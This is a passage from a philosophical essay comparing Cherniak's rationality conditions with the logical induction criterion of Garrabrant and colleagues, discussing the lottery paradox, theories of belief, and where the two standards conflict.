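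Counting any price of 90 cents or more as a belief also causes trouble. If a digit of π is too remote for anyone to predict, a sensible reasoner prices each of the ten possible values at 10 cents, and so prices "it isn't a 0", "it isn't a 1" and the rest at 90 cents. Logical induction gives the same prices for a long list of such digits, if the digits are pseudorandom. The reasoner then has ten beliefs that together imply that the digit is none of the ten values. If Cherniak's normative condition applied to these beliefs, and combining them looked useful, she would have to draw that conclusion.

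Raising the cut-off to 99 cents doesn't help, because the same thing happens with the hundred possible values of two digits in a row. This is the lottery paradox, and it affects any attempt to turn probabilities into plain beliefs. It has little effect on the four verdicts, since they depend on beliefs that people hold with near certainty, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 or that one is playing the trumpet. But it means there is no general way to translate one standard into the other.

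### Why logical induction corresponds to the normative condition

Cherniak's minimal condition allows a believer to miss any particular inference, except perhaps the most obvious, and logical induction similarly allows an inductor to be wrong on any particular day. But the two answer different questions. The minimal condition is a requirement for having beliefs at all. Garrabrant and colleagues take beliefs for granted, since in their framework a belief state is just a list of sentences with prices, and a list with nonsense prices still qualifies.

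Garrabrant and colleagues' view of belief is therefore close to the assent theory, which Cherniak rejected because it can't be used to predict what people will do. This is no objection as long as they are describing good reasoning and not predicting behaviour. But they also expect that logical inductors could replace the logically omniscient reasoners in economics and game theory, where some models are meant to predict behaviour. We couldn't use the logical induction criterion alone to predict whether Holmes's opponent will run for her photograph when she hears "fire", since it is compatible with anything she does in the next minute. An economist would have to choose a particular logical inductor, with definite prices every day, and defend that choice.

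Cherniak's normative condition matches Garrabrant and colleagues' standard much better. It applies to someone who already has beliefs and concerns how well she reasons from them. Someone who fails it has reasoned badly but still has her beliefs, and the same is true of someone whom a trader exploits. The normative condition also requires every inference that is sound, feasible and apparently useful, while the minimal condition requires only some of them. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly require that *no* efficient trader succeed, so in the long run the reasoner has to pick up every pattern that such a trader could profit from.

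The two standards would still serve different purposes. Cherniak thought his normative condition was what Alvin Goldman needed for "epistemics", a discipline Goldman proposed in 1978 to give people intellectual advice suited to their abilities. Logical induction can't provide such advice, because nothing a person could do today would count as a mistake by its standard.

The two standards conflict in one respect. Cherniak counts any addition of a sentence to a person's beliefs as an inference, even if she is unaware of making it. From some day on, a logical inductor must be nearly certain of the *n*th conjunction of copies of "1 + 1 = 2" by day *n*, and the same holds for every other list of theorems that an efficient program can write out. A person with ordinary desires who did this would make endless useless inferences, which Cherniak's word "only" rules out. She therefore can't meet both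 standards, however much computing power she has.

She could meet both standards if she had a desire that made all these inferences useful, such as a desire never to let an efficient trader make unlimited profit. Cherniak's condition would then require her to make the inferences as soon as they became feasible, whereas logical induction would let her put off starting for as many days as she liked.
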